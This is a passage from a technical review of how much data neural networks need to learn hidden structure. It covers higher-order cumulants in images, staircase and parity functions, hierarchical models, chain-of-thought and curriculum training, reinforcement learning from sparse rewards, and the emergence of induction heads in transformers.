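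Székely and colleagues proved that no test can reliably distinguish this data from pure noise if n grows more slowly than d. In exhaustive searches on small problems, the success rate rose steeply when n was around d. They derived the d² requirement for efficient methods from the low-degree conjecture discussed in the introduction, and SQ bounds lead to the same figure. On this artificial problem, networks with one hidden layer learned to distinguish the two kinds of data with a number of examples that grew as d², the same scaling as the best known efficient algorithms. Methods with fixed random features did no better than guessing.

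### FastICA on ImageNet

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt then tested whether FastICA also goes through a search phase on real images. They whitened random patches from ImageNet and ran the algorithm from random starting directions. The test loss stayed close to its initial value with n = 2d patches, but fell clearly from the beginning with n = 2d². For patches of 16 by 16 pixels (d = 256), n would be 512 and 131,072, whereas FastICA should need billions of patches based on the model.

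One possible reason for the early success is that real images have a nonzero third cumulant, while the model's is zero. A signal in the third cumulant would put the border between failure and slow progress at about d² examples. To test this, the researchers let the hidden variable be −1, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which gives a third cumulant of 1 and a fourth cumulant of 0. FastICA found no signal because its contrast functions are symmetric and therefore insensitive to odd cumulants.

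Heavy tails were another candidate. The hidden variable in the basic model takes only two values, while filter responses to images are closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Simulations with a Laplace variable gave the same growth with d as before. But the long tails made results vary more at the limited sizes researchers can simulate, and this variation may have helped FastICA succeed at 2d².

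Ricci, Bardone and Goldt think it most likely that the non-Gaussian signal in images is strong enough to compensate for the algorithm's poor scaling. To measure its strength, they divided the average fourth power of the patches' components along Gabor filters by the same average along random directions. This ratio is 2 in a version of the model with a Laplace variable. For images it approached a larger value, but it changed so slowly with patch size that they could not determine that value precisely. A scaling law for very large d may therefore be a poor guide to patches of ordinary size.

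Another possible reason is that images have many non-Gaussian directions, since an edge can appear at any position and angle. With 1,000 unrelated directions, the one closest to a random start would typically have an overlap about 3.4 times the usual 1/√d. By the rough calculation above, the amount of data FastICA needs falls as the sixth power of the starting overlap, so it would need about 1,500 times less. That would explain only part of the gap at d = 256, which is a factor of about 33,000. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt leave models with several non-Gaussian directions to future work.

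### Why this is not evidence of a hard phase

FastICA's failure at n = 2d shows that one algorithm has a search phase on real images. This would be a hard phase only if 2d patches were enough to determine a non-Gaussian direction and other efficient methods also failed to find it.

So few patches may not determine the answer, because they can contain convincing false directions. Suppose we have 512 vectors of pure Gaussian noise with d = 256. Each has a length of about 16, so its component in its own direction is also about 16, and the fourth power of that is about 65,536. Choosing that direction would add about 128 to the average fourth power, which should be 3. An ICA method that maximizes kurtosis would therefore favor a direction that points at one noisy example. With 131,072 vectors, the same effect adds only about 0.5. In general it adds about d²/n, which is a simple reason why methods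 based on the fourth power need about d² examples when the true directions have heavy tails. The contrast function in the ImageNet experiment limits the influence of extreme values, so it is less vulnerable to this error.

Another efficient method appears to work at n = 2d. To obtain the Gabor filters for their measurement of signal strength, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt reduced the patches to their 50 leading principal components and then ran FastICA. They used training sets of 2d to 5d patches and measured the filters' responses on separate images. For 64 by 64 patches, even the smallest training set has at least 8,192 patches, well above 50² = 2,500.

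They also found Gabor filters by gradient descent on 100,000 patches of 64 by 64 pixels, each reduced to 600 components. Each original patch has at least 4,096 numbers, so d² is at least almost 17 million. Efficient methods can therefore find edge filters in real images with far less data than the spiked cumulant model requires. These filters lie among the directions of large variance, so finer patterns could still be harder to find. But the failure at n = 2d seems to come from running FastICA on all the whitened dimensions.

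Convolutional networks have another advantage over the model, because they apply each first-layer filter at many positions in every image. A standard AlexNet filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, so d is 363 and d³ is about 48 million. The AlexNet in the experiment used 128 images per step. If each image holds 400 non-overlapping patches of that size, the network has trained on about 51 million patches after 1,000 steps, around when the filters begin to form. The close match is probably a coincidence, because patches from the same image are not independent. But with this much data, even the slow d³ rate need not make edge filters hard to learn.

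### How correlated variables shorten the search

The covariance in the spiked cumulant model contains no information about v, which makes v as hard to find as possible. Bardone and Goldt studied what happens when simpler statistics do contain some information about v.

*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) studies a model in which a network learns to distinguish two classes of d-dimensional inputs. One class is pure noise. The other has a direction u with unusually large variance and a separate non-Gaussian direction v. In this second class, one random number sets each example's component along u and another sets its component along v. If these numbers are independent, one-pass training of a single neuron finds u from about d log² d examples but needs about d³ to find v. If they are positively correlated, about d log² d examples are enough for both.

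Without the correlation, the neuron's overlap with v grows at a rate proportional to the cube of that overlap. At d = 256, the cube starts at about 1/4,096. With the correlation, the growth rate also includes a term proportional to the neuron's overlap with u, which starts at about 1/16 and grows quickly. Tilting u toward v doesn't help if the two random numbers remain independent.

Bardone and Goldt tested this with a network of 512 neurons at d = 128. The network began to use the higher-order cumulants after about a million steps when the numbers were independent, and after about 10,000 steps when the sign of the first number determined the second.

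The correlation also helps other algorithms because it makes v visible in the covariance. At the signal strengths in this simulation, and with u and v perpendicular, the direction of largest variance has an overlap of about 0.29 with v. PCA could therefore weakly recover v from a number of examples proportional to d. The gap between d and d² disappears, much as the hard phase in sparse parity does when the bits are unbalanced.

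The evidence that natural images work this way is indirect. When Bardone and Goldt trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, the test loss fell smoothly, without the long plateaus that appeared with independent variables. The curve resembled the one from the correlated model, but other kinds of structure can also remove a plateau.

### Unequal variances in images

One such structure is that images vary more in some directions than in others. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) studied this in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* by splitting images into waves. Each wave has an *amplitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (its position). If the statistics of a set of images don't change when the images shift, the average squared amplitudes determine the covariance, and the phases affect only higher-order cumulants. Edges depend on the phases, because waves must line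 up to form a sharp boundary. An image built from the phases of a bird photograph and the amplitudes of a snake photograph still looks like a noisy bird.

The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on unaltered patches and on patches whose phases came from the opposite class. At first it did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the altered patches as it began to use the phases.

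In a mathematical model, the difference between two classes lies in the phase of a single wave. If all directions have equal variance, one-pass training of a single neuron needs at least about d³ examples, and d³ log² d are enough. But in natural images, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a few low-frequency waves account for much of the variance.

To measure the effect of this uneven spectrum, Ricci, Merger and Goldt trained networks on the original texture data and on two altered versions in which only the phases distinguished the classes. In one, they set every amplitude to 1, which made the spectrum flat. In the other, they gave the patches of one class amplitudes from the other class, which kept the spectrum's natural shape. Learning started much later with the flat spectrum than with the natural one. A deeper convolutional network showed the same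 effect on ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, and the team confirmed it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

In the last version, the natural spectrum contained no information about the class, so it must have helped in another way. According to the team's analysis, large variance strengthens the signal. If the wave with the altered phase has variance λ, the part of the loss that reveals it is λ² times larger than it would be with variance 1. At d = 256, that part starts at about 1/65,536 when λ is 1, and at about 1/256 when λ is 16, the square root of d. In a simulation with d = 300, the neuron quickly learned all the directions of large variance, then lost its overlap with those that didn't help classification.

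The team conjectures that for spectra like this, the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than d. Their calculation covers a simplified spectrum with a few large variances, and they did not calculate one of the noise terms a proof would need. The amplitude experiments don't depend on the conjecture and are direct evidence that unequal variances speed up learning on real images.

This also helps explain why FastICA performed poorly on whitened patches. Whitening removes the differences in variance that would direct a learner to the most useful part of the space. The successful ICA runs first reduced the patches to their leading principal components, which keeps some of that information.

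### Simple statistics first

A network that learns the covariance first can use it to find higher-order patterns, and experiments suggest that networks do learn in this order. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) quotes a conjecture by Refinetti and colleagues that any model with adjustable weights that is trained to classify by stochastic gradient descent starts out biased toward lower-order statistics.

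In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) extended the evidence to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. They trained one on grayscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on both real images and Gaussian copies with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from both. After that it did better on the real images, which means it had begun to use higher-order cumulants. Faces from the CelebA data set gave the same result.

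In their simplified theory, a single neuron learns the covariance from slightly more than d examples but needs about d³ to learn a separate pattern in the fourth cumulant. Correlation between the two patterns again lowers the second requirement to about d, up to logarithmic factors. A grayscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so d² is about a million and d³ about a billion, but the training set has only 50,000 images. Bardone and colleagues say that even a requirement of d² would not fully explain how quickly the network starts to use higher-order statistics. They attribute the mismatch to their model, which isolates the higher-order signal completely.

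Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, varied the higher-order cumulants more flexibly. They passed Gaussian numbers through a sum of Hermite polynomials with adjustable weights. The data remain Gaussian if the sum has only constant and linear terms, but adding a second- or third-degree term makes them asymmetric or changes their tails. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to tell these data from standard Gaussian noise, then tested it on both the true data and a Gaussian substitute with the same mean and covariance. The network used the mean and covariance first, and only later did it perform better on the true data than on the substitute.

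They repeated the experiment with synthetic pictures of T-shirts from a generator they had trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. In the main experiment, the classes differ in mean and covariance. With 128 inputs that each have an average of about 0.4, the two class means are about 4.5 noise standard deviations apart, so a network can solve most of the task without higher-order cumulants. The experiment shows the order in which a network learns these statistics, but it doesn't measure how much data a purely higher-order signal would require.

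### Can Gaussian data stand in for real images?

Most of the thresholds in earlier sections assume Gaussian inputs. The main defense of this assumption is *Gaussian universality*, the finding that some learning methods have almost the same learning curve on the original data as on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews such results for shallow networks on data from generative models and for methods that train only an output layer on top of random features. Other results cover a broader class of models when n is proportional to d.

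The reason is similar to the central limit theorem. A model's score is often a weighted sum of many inputs, which can be close to Gaussian even if the inputs are not. The approach has had some success on realistic data. Barbier and colleagues' predictions held for images of handwritten digits, although a random network supplied the labels. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by Bruno Loureiro and colleagues that uses a teacher-student model to study learning curves on realistic data sets with fixed features. Sebastian Goldt co-wrote the 2021 paper and much of the work on higher-order cumulants, so the disagreement is largely about where the approximation applies.

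A Gaussian substitute with the same mean and covariance as the data can give wrong predictions even for simple images. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) reports an experiment on the raw pixels of handwritten digits, with 3s and 6s in one class and 4s and 7s in the other. The Gaussian substitute gave the wrong distribution of scores, and the performance it predicted differed substantially from the real performance. A theory that allowed for non-Gaussian data closely matched the distribution of scores.

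These findings are compatible because the accuracy of the Gaussian approximation depends on what the model has learned. A sum with random weights mixes many inputs and is often nearly Gaussian, but a Gabor filter's weights pick out a direction in which the data are strongly non-Gaussian. In the diffusion experiment, the approximation failed partway through training, as Gaussian copies matched real images for only about the first 1,000 steps. A Gaussian model can therefore describe early training, but it cannot predict how much data a network needs to discover edges from higher-order cumulants, because those cumulants are zero in Gaussian data.

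## Hierarchical data, worked steps and curricula

In natural images, unequal variances and correlated variables let a network find patterns without a long blind search. More generally, the main argument that hard phases are rare in practice is that complex rules usually consist of simpler parts. If the data carry some signal about each part, a network can learn the parts one at a time instead of having to find the whole rule at once.

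### Staircase functions

The smallest example uses d random bits, each +1 or −1. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, so the other d − 3 bits are irrelevant. The average of the label times x₁ is 1, while the same average for any other single bit is 0, so training can detect x₁ from the start. Once a neuron has a large weight on x₁, its slope depends on x₁, and the gradient for x₂ includes the average of label × x₁ × x₂, which is also 1 because of the second term. After the weight on x₂ has grown, the third term makes x₃ detectable in the same way.

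If the label is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the problem is an ordinary three-bit parity with no such first step, and a network needs on the order of d² examples.

With d = 1,000, someone with a spreadsheet could solve the staircase from about 300 examples by averaging the product of the label and each bit. The average would be roughly 1 for x₁ and would rarely exceed 0.4 for irrelevant bits. Multiplying every label by x₁ and averaging again reveals x₂, and another round reveals x₃. Solving the parity by checking three-bit subsets could require up to 166 million checks.

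*The merged-staircase property* (2022) turns this idea into a general condition for networks with one hidden layer. A function satisfies the condition if we can order its terms so that each one adds at most one new bit. When the number of relevant bits is fixed, the condition is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions are certain functions whose symmetry makes training stall.

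Real data may have incomplete staircases. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the first bit is easy to find, but the other three then have to be found together, which is about as hard as learning a three-bit parity. A term can also be too weak to help, since picking out one with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 1 takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples.

### The random hierarchy model

A picture of an animal contains a face, the face contains eyes, and the eyes contain edges. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial version of this structure, the *random hierarchy model*. The model replaces a class label with a string of s symbols, drawn from m strings allowed for that class. It then replaces each symbol with s lower-level symbols, drawn from m strings allowed for that symbol, and so on for L levels. The learner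 sees only the bottom row, which has d = s^L symbols, and has to name the class. The allowed strings are chosen at random when the task is set up, and each string can come from only one label or symbol.

Suppose there are eight classes and eight symbols at each level, and each symbol can turn into any of eight pairs. Every possible string of symbols is then a valid input. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks learn the task from about m^L examples per class, which gives the following totals.

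| Levels L | Input length d | Examples a deep network needs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

The number of training examples a deep network needs grows as a power of d, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. In tests on inputs of four symbols, networks with one hidden layer had to see a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks also failed when trained in a way that barely changed their internal features.

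The deep networks succeed by finding synonyms, which are pairs of symbols with the same parent. Everything above a pair depends only on its parent, so synonyms occur equally often in each class. Pairs with different parents usually don't, because the random rules make some parents more common in some classes. A learner can therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair appears in each class. With three levels, the true frequencies vary by about 35 percent of their average. Each combination of pair, position and class appears about eight times in 4,096 examples, so the random error in the counts is also about 35 percent. With fewer examples, the error is larger than the differences the learner needs to detect.

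A network that treats synonyms alike has in effect replaced each pair with its parent and halved the length of the input. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the internal responses changed. The networks needed the same number of training examples to become insensitive to the swaps as they did to learn the task.

The researchers then chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class. Deep networks with the right architecture did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs. With two classes, two symbols and two pairs per symbol, this version is a parity problem. Depth therefore helps only if the low-level parts are correlated with the label.

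Even the ordinary version can have a gap between the number of examples that is statistically necessary and the number a deep network needs. In the example with three levels, the hidden rules contain about 490 bits and each label provides at most 3, so learning the rules takes at least 163 examples. Cagnetta and colleagues describe a clustering method that should find the synonyms from roughly 1,450 examples, while the deep network needs about 4,096. Hierarchical signal makes the problem manageable for large inputs, but the network still needs more examples than the statistical minimum.

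To connect the model to real images, the team guessed that CIFAR-10 has three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. With those values, the model requires about 1,000 to 30,000 images, comparable to the number modern networks need. But a range that wide is easy to match, and nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these hierarchies efficiently, with only slightly more examples than the m^L rate. The proof trains one layer at a time and assumes that the network's designer knows s. The other half of the original conjecture, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, remains unproved. Ren and colleagues also give three conditions that they present as sufficient, but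 not necessary, for layer-by-layer training to work on other data: the label correlates with the low-level parts, each layer doesn't fit patterns that belong to higher layers, and the features it learns are useful to the next layer.

### Deep learning as repeated filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified account of how deep networks learn such hierarchies. Their procedure treats each input as a list of numbers z and averages the matrix label × zzᵀ over the examples. It keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and the direction in which z correlates with the label. It then passes these features through many random neurons to get a new, richer list z, and repeats the process for the next layer. The averaged matrix resembles the one in the spectral method for phase retrieval, except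 that each example is weighted by its label.

The researchers derive the procedure as an approximation to early gradient descent when the starting weights are tiny and much smaller in each successive layer. A new feature appears only when its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise, which is proportional to √(D/n), where D is the effective number of dimensions still to be searched and n is the number of samples. Halving the correlation therefore quadruples the data required.

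Depth helps because a pattern that is complex in the input can be simple in the features a network learns along the way. In one solvable example, the hidden features are quadratic functions of the input, and the label depends on a quadratic function of those features. With d = 100 and 10 hidden features, a method with fixed random features needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million, to do better than guessing. Repeated filtering needs about d^2.5, or 100,000, because it learns the hidden features first, and the remaining task is quadratic in only 10 variables. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell when the number of examples reached about the predicted scale.

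Dandi and colleagues also ran the procedure on CIFAR-10 images, with animals in one class and vehicles in the other. It outperformed fixed random features and matched or beat gradient descent when data or training steps were limited. Its first-layer filters included edge detectors. Networks trained for longer on more data did better. The team presents the procedure as a way to understand training rather than a replacement for it.

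The most direct test of the rule measured how many images were needed for individual features to become stable, and the results were close to the predictions. However, the test used features found by the filtering procedure itself. An ordinary network's features did move toward these early in training, but they appeared in clear stages only when the network was trained one layer at a time.

These results support the argument from intermediate signal for part of an image task, since a procedure that uses only simple correlations at each layer makes real progress on photographs. They don't show that simple signals exist for correcting the remaining errors. The procedure also looks only for linear and quadratic signals, and Dandi and colleagues expect higher-order versions to involve much harder search problems.

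### Parity with worked steps

When the data lack intermediate signal, adding worked steps can supply it. Suppose the label is the XOR of eight secret bits out of 1,000. A worked solution could give the XOR of four pairs of those bits, then combine the results two at a time. This takes seven XORs, each involving two earlier values, and each extra secret bit adds only one more. A learner searching for one pair of bits has 499,500 candidates, while a learner searching for all eight at once has 2.4 × 10^19.

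Researchers call such written-out steps a *chain of thought*. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work showed a one-layer transformer can learn parity this way from a number of examples polynomial in d and k. The training data must include the intermediate results, so that training corrects the model at every step.

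Without those results, a lower bound applies. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the known hardness of parity to training on a finite sample. More examples can make the problem harder for gradient-based methods, because the chance correlations between different parities nearly vanish as the sample grows, and the gradient then hardly depends on which parity is correct. Like the SQ bounds, this result doesn't cover Gaussian elimination.

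*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a model need not keep writing the steps. It considers parities in which k grows in proportion to d. When gradient methods are given only final answers and a polynomial amount of data, they can do no better than guessing. When training also supplies intermediate results and proceeds in log₂ k stages, a transformer with log₂ k layers learns to carry out the steps internally. Each stage needs slightly more than d² examples, ignoring constants. For 512 secret bits out of 1,000, that means nine stages of somewhat over a million examples each.

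*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives upper bounds on a model's error on the parity of all the input bits. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the input if the model answers directly, but only linearly if it writes out steps. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that direct answers must fail.

### Repeated composition and easy examples

Parity is an artificial task, but many questions require a model to chain facts together. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking a model what day John plays, given that he plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. The model has to recall that quarterbacks play football.

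Their formal version, *k-fold composition*, repeats this k times. Each round moves an item among N positions, first according to a hidden rearrangement that is the same in every example, then according to one listed in the prompt. The label is the item's final position. To answer new questions, the model has to learn all k hidden rearrangements. With 5 positions and 16 rounds, there are about 1.8 × 10^33 possible sets of hidden rearrangements. Identifying the right set takes 111 bits, and each label provides at most 2.3 bits, so roughly 50 examples could in principle be enough.

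Wang and colleagues proved that the number of queries or examples an SQ algorithm needs grows exponentially with k if it sees only the final labels. As in parity, a partial solution has almost no correlation with the label. The bound covers only SQ algorithms.

Starting training with easy examples removes the difficulty. In the team's *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly hard training tasks, the transformer first learns one round, then two, then four, and so on. Each new layer only has to join two results that the layer below already produces. A polynomial number of examples, about k⁴N⁶ for k rounds and N positions, is then enough to guarantee success. For 16 rounds and 5 positions, this is around a billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is still far above the minimum of about 50.

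The same guarantee holds if the model trains on all the difficulty levels together instead of in a fixed order. A later layer gets almost no gradient until the layer below it produces useful output, so the layers learn in order even though the data are mixed, as they are in most large training sets.

Wang and colleagues also trained standard transformers with Adam on the four-round task. A model trained on a mixture of one, two and four rounds, with 100,000 examples, learned the task, while a model trained only on four rounds failed. The theory covers a simplified transformer with some weights fixed in advance, so this small experiment is evidence that the effect doesn't depend on those simplifications.

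### Learning from a final reward

Reinforcement learning can train a model without worked solutions. The model produces its own attempts at a problem, a checker rewards those with the right final answer, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs about 1/p attempts on average to get one success. At p = 0.1 percent, that is 1,000 attempts, and there is a 37 percent chance that the first 1,000 all fail.

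A simple calculation shows why progress can look sudden. Suppose p is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, of a single adjustable number. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². When p is small, this expression is close to p², which gives the same slow start as the search phase for He₃. If p starts at a small value p₀, it stays small for a time proportional to 1/p₀ and then rises quickly.

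*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that fit this pattern. Models were rewarded only for producing a particular quotation. Qwen2-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, initially succeeded about 3.5 percent of the time, made no visible progress for 40 steps, and then learned the task. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, started at about 0.5 percent and did not learn it. By the simple formula, its plateau should last seven times as long, or around 280 steps, so a short run could not distinguish a delay from a permanent failure. The two models also differ in other ways. When a quotation never appeared in a model's attempts, the reward stayed at zero. Models first trained on the quotation itself learned quickly.

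In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured the take-off more precisely, using a puzzle world where they controlled everything the model had seen. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest on 80 percent of tries, except in the 5 percent of games where the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work than trying the key again. The team trained small transformers from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player, and varied how often those games showed a switch at the right moment.

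The reinforcement learning method groups attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt with the others in its group. If every attempt in a group fails, the comparison gives no information. Before training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch. This number predicted a run's chance of success, which was 10 percent at 10 groups, 50 percent at about 35, and 90 percent at 80.

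Of 210 runs on nine puzzles of this kind, 138 learned to switch tools on none of them, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. The successful runs had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool. In one of them, the model never tried the other tool on one puzzle during training, yet its probability of switching on that puzzle rose by 93 percentage points.

The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With a total of 102,400 attempts, groups of 4 or 16 succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, but groups of 256 succeeded in only 1 of 10 because there were far fewer of them. Presenting each problem eight times instead of once raised the success of groups of 256 to 10 of 10 runs.

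When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because the key still won most games. But at 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs succeeded when given four to eight times as many attempts, so the earlier runs had failed because they had too few attempts. The threshold of 35 groups is specific to these puzzles and training settings. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the team has not yet tested the count on a large pretrained model.

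This result also bears on the debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang Yue and others, which found that reinforcement learning rarely enables a model to solve problems that the starting model could not solve in many attempts. In the puzzle world, training with a budget below the threshold strengthens what the model already does, while a budget above it lets the model acquire a skill it had almost never used.

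### How pretraining supplies the first successes

For language models, the starting value of p comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that *coverage*, a measure of how much probability the pretrained model gives to good answers, is necessary and sufficient for success in later training and in methods that pick the best of many attempts. Learning to predict the next word improves coverage as a by-product, and coverage generalizes from the training text faster than the usual measure of prediction error. That measure can therefore be a poor guide to whether reinforcement learning will work.

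Small gains in pretraining can make a large difference on long problems because errors compound across steps, as in the ten-step example in the introduction. With 30 steps, raising the accuracy per step from 50 to 80 percent cuts the average number of attempts per success from about a billion to about 800. Reinforcement learning could therefore start working after a moderate improvement in pretraining, which is one way a benchmark score could jump.

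On hard practical tasks, the first successes can still be too rare for a model to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. After 146 steps, only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test, and the average reward was 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16. Training was stable, but the model had not learned to fix more bugs. Rare success was not the only difficulty. The run used only about 280 problems, and the reward came at the end of each attempt, without showing which of roughly ten actions had mattered.

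### Choosing the training problems

Adding easier problems can help, as can a larger budget. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested existing methods on a task where the starting model never succeeded. None of them raised the success rate above zero, but training succeeded after adding problems that the model could sometimes solve, without changing the reward for final answers.

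Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that the mix of easy and hard training problems can determine whether a transformer learns a multi-step task in polynomial time. In their task, a prompt lists the links of two equally long chains in mixed order and gives a starting point on one of them. The model moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward only if that is the chain it started on. Before training, it has a slight bias toward moving forward. If a fixed share of the training problems start near the end of a chain, a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain in polynomial time, and the skill carries over to much longer routes. If all the problems start far from the end, the model's behavior hardly changes, even over a training time that grows exponentially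 with chain length.

Rewards are common in this case, because a model that moves at random still reaches the correct end about half the time, but those successes don't depend on following the chain. Suppose each move has a 10 percent chance of jumping to an unrelated point, after which both ends are equally likely. A route of 3 moves avoids any jump 73 percent of the time, while a route of 50 moves does so only 0.5 percent of the time. On long routes, the reward is therefore almost equally likely to be earned or missed, whatever the model does. The 1/p rule applies only if p is the probability of succeeding by the method that training should reinforce.

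Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations with 15 levels of difficulty and measured its accuracy on the hardest level.

| Training problems | Accuracy on level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training without the hardest problems therefore worked much better than training only on them. Easy problems still helped when the team kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of hardest problems and the training budget the same. Training on very easy problems alone did not work. The model trained only on level 15 still solved about half of the problems, so the effect is weaker than in the theorem, where learning nearly stops. The experiments also cover only one kind of mathematical task.

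### Where the steps come from

Worked steps and easy examples add information to the data, which is one of the things that should help when every known efficient algorithm fails. The original problem, with only the final labels, still has its hard phase. Whether this matters in practice depends on how often data comes with useful steps, and how much money or effort it takes to obtain them.

For parity, producing the worked steps requires the entire search. Someone must already know which two bits are secret to write down their XOR, so the steps reveal the answer the learner is supposed to find. Learning from such steps shows that a transformer can absorb a known solution, but not that it could have discovered one.

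Composition is different because easy cases can arise without anyone solving the hard ones. People write that quarterbacks play football without having any question about John in mind, and a large body of text contains many such single links. For tasks like this, natural data could well supply the easy cases that lead up to the hard ones. Wang and colleagues' result on mixed data suggests that nobody would have to sort the examples by difficulty.

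Other tasks are unlikely to provide such steps. Deep networks fail to learn the random hierarchy model when it has no low-level correlations, even though its rules are just as hierarchical, so a task made of simple parts can still be hard. Ciphers are a practical example. Their designers try to ensure that a key with most of its bits right decrypts a message no better than a random key, so that a partly correct key gives no signal.

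Tasks such as difficult mathematics and programming fall in between, with worked solutions that exist because people spent years producing them. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* describes training on human-written or model-generated solutions as a way around zero rewards. A model that generates such solutions must itself have learned from earlier solutions, easier problems or a great many attempts. A language model's success on such a task is therefore weak evidence of how hard the task is to learn from final answers alone. To find out, researchers would have to train a model without the worked solutions or easier versions of the task and check whether it still learns the task.

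## Sudden learning in small transformers

It is hard to tell what made a task learnable for a large language model, because so much of the training data is unknown. When researchers train a small transformer from scratch, they know exactly what data it used, and they can repeat a run with one change to check whether a sudden improvement comes earlier or later. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words, characters or numbers. Its *attention heads* control how much information each position takes from the others, and many sudden improvements come when a head learns which positions to draw from.

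### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head predicts B. This normally takes two layers. A head in the first layer gives each token a record of the token before it, so B carries a record of A. The induction head in the next layer attends to the token whose record matches the current A, which is B, and copies it.

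Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that this ability appears abruptly. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads formed in their models between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the training loss showed a small bump. To test the cause, Olsson and colleagues built the first of the two steps into the architecture, which let the circuit form within one layer. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form it unless the layer is extremely wide, so it fails because it is too small, but the delay in deeper models needs another explanation.

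Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for what sets the timing. They trained models on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size B (the number of text chunks per step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per chunk). Most had two layers and 50 million parameters. The number of tokens before induction heads began to form was close to

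574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the timing hardly changed across three random seeds.

With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and about 410 million for a batch size of 512. Training with the larger batches takes nine times as many tokens but fewer than a third as many steps, about 780 instead of 2,800. The delay therefore depends largely on how training uses the data, since a delay caused only by too little information should end after about the same number of tokens in both cases.

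The data still has to contain a signal. No induction heads formed within a billion tokens when chunks were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 percent of chunks contained a repeated pair of adjacent tokens. Above 30 percent, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started, but they did not start earlier.

The scoring method doesn't explain the jump either. A direct measure of attention to the correct token also rose abruptly, slightly before the model's accuracy did.

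### Why the heads take time to form

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the delay in a model simple enough to analyze. The model is a transformer with two attention layers, and all its weights start at zero. Each sequence lists N items with their labels, then repeats one item, and the model must predict that item's label. In the mathematical version, every training step uses the average over all possible sequences, so there is no sampling noise and no shortage of data.

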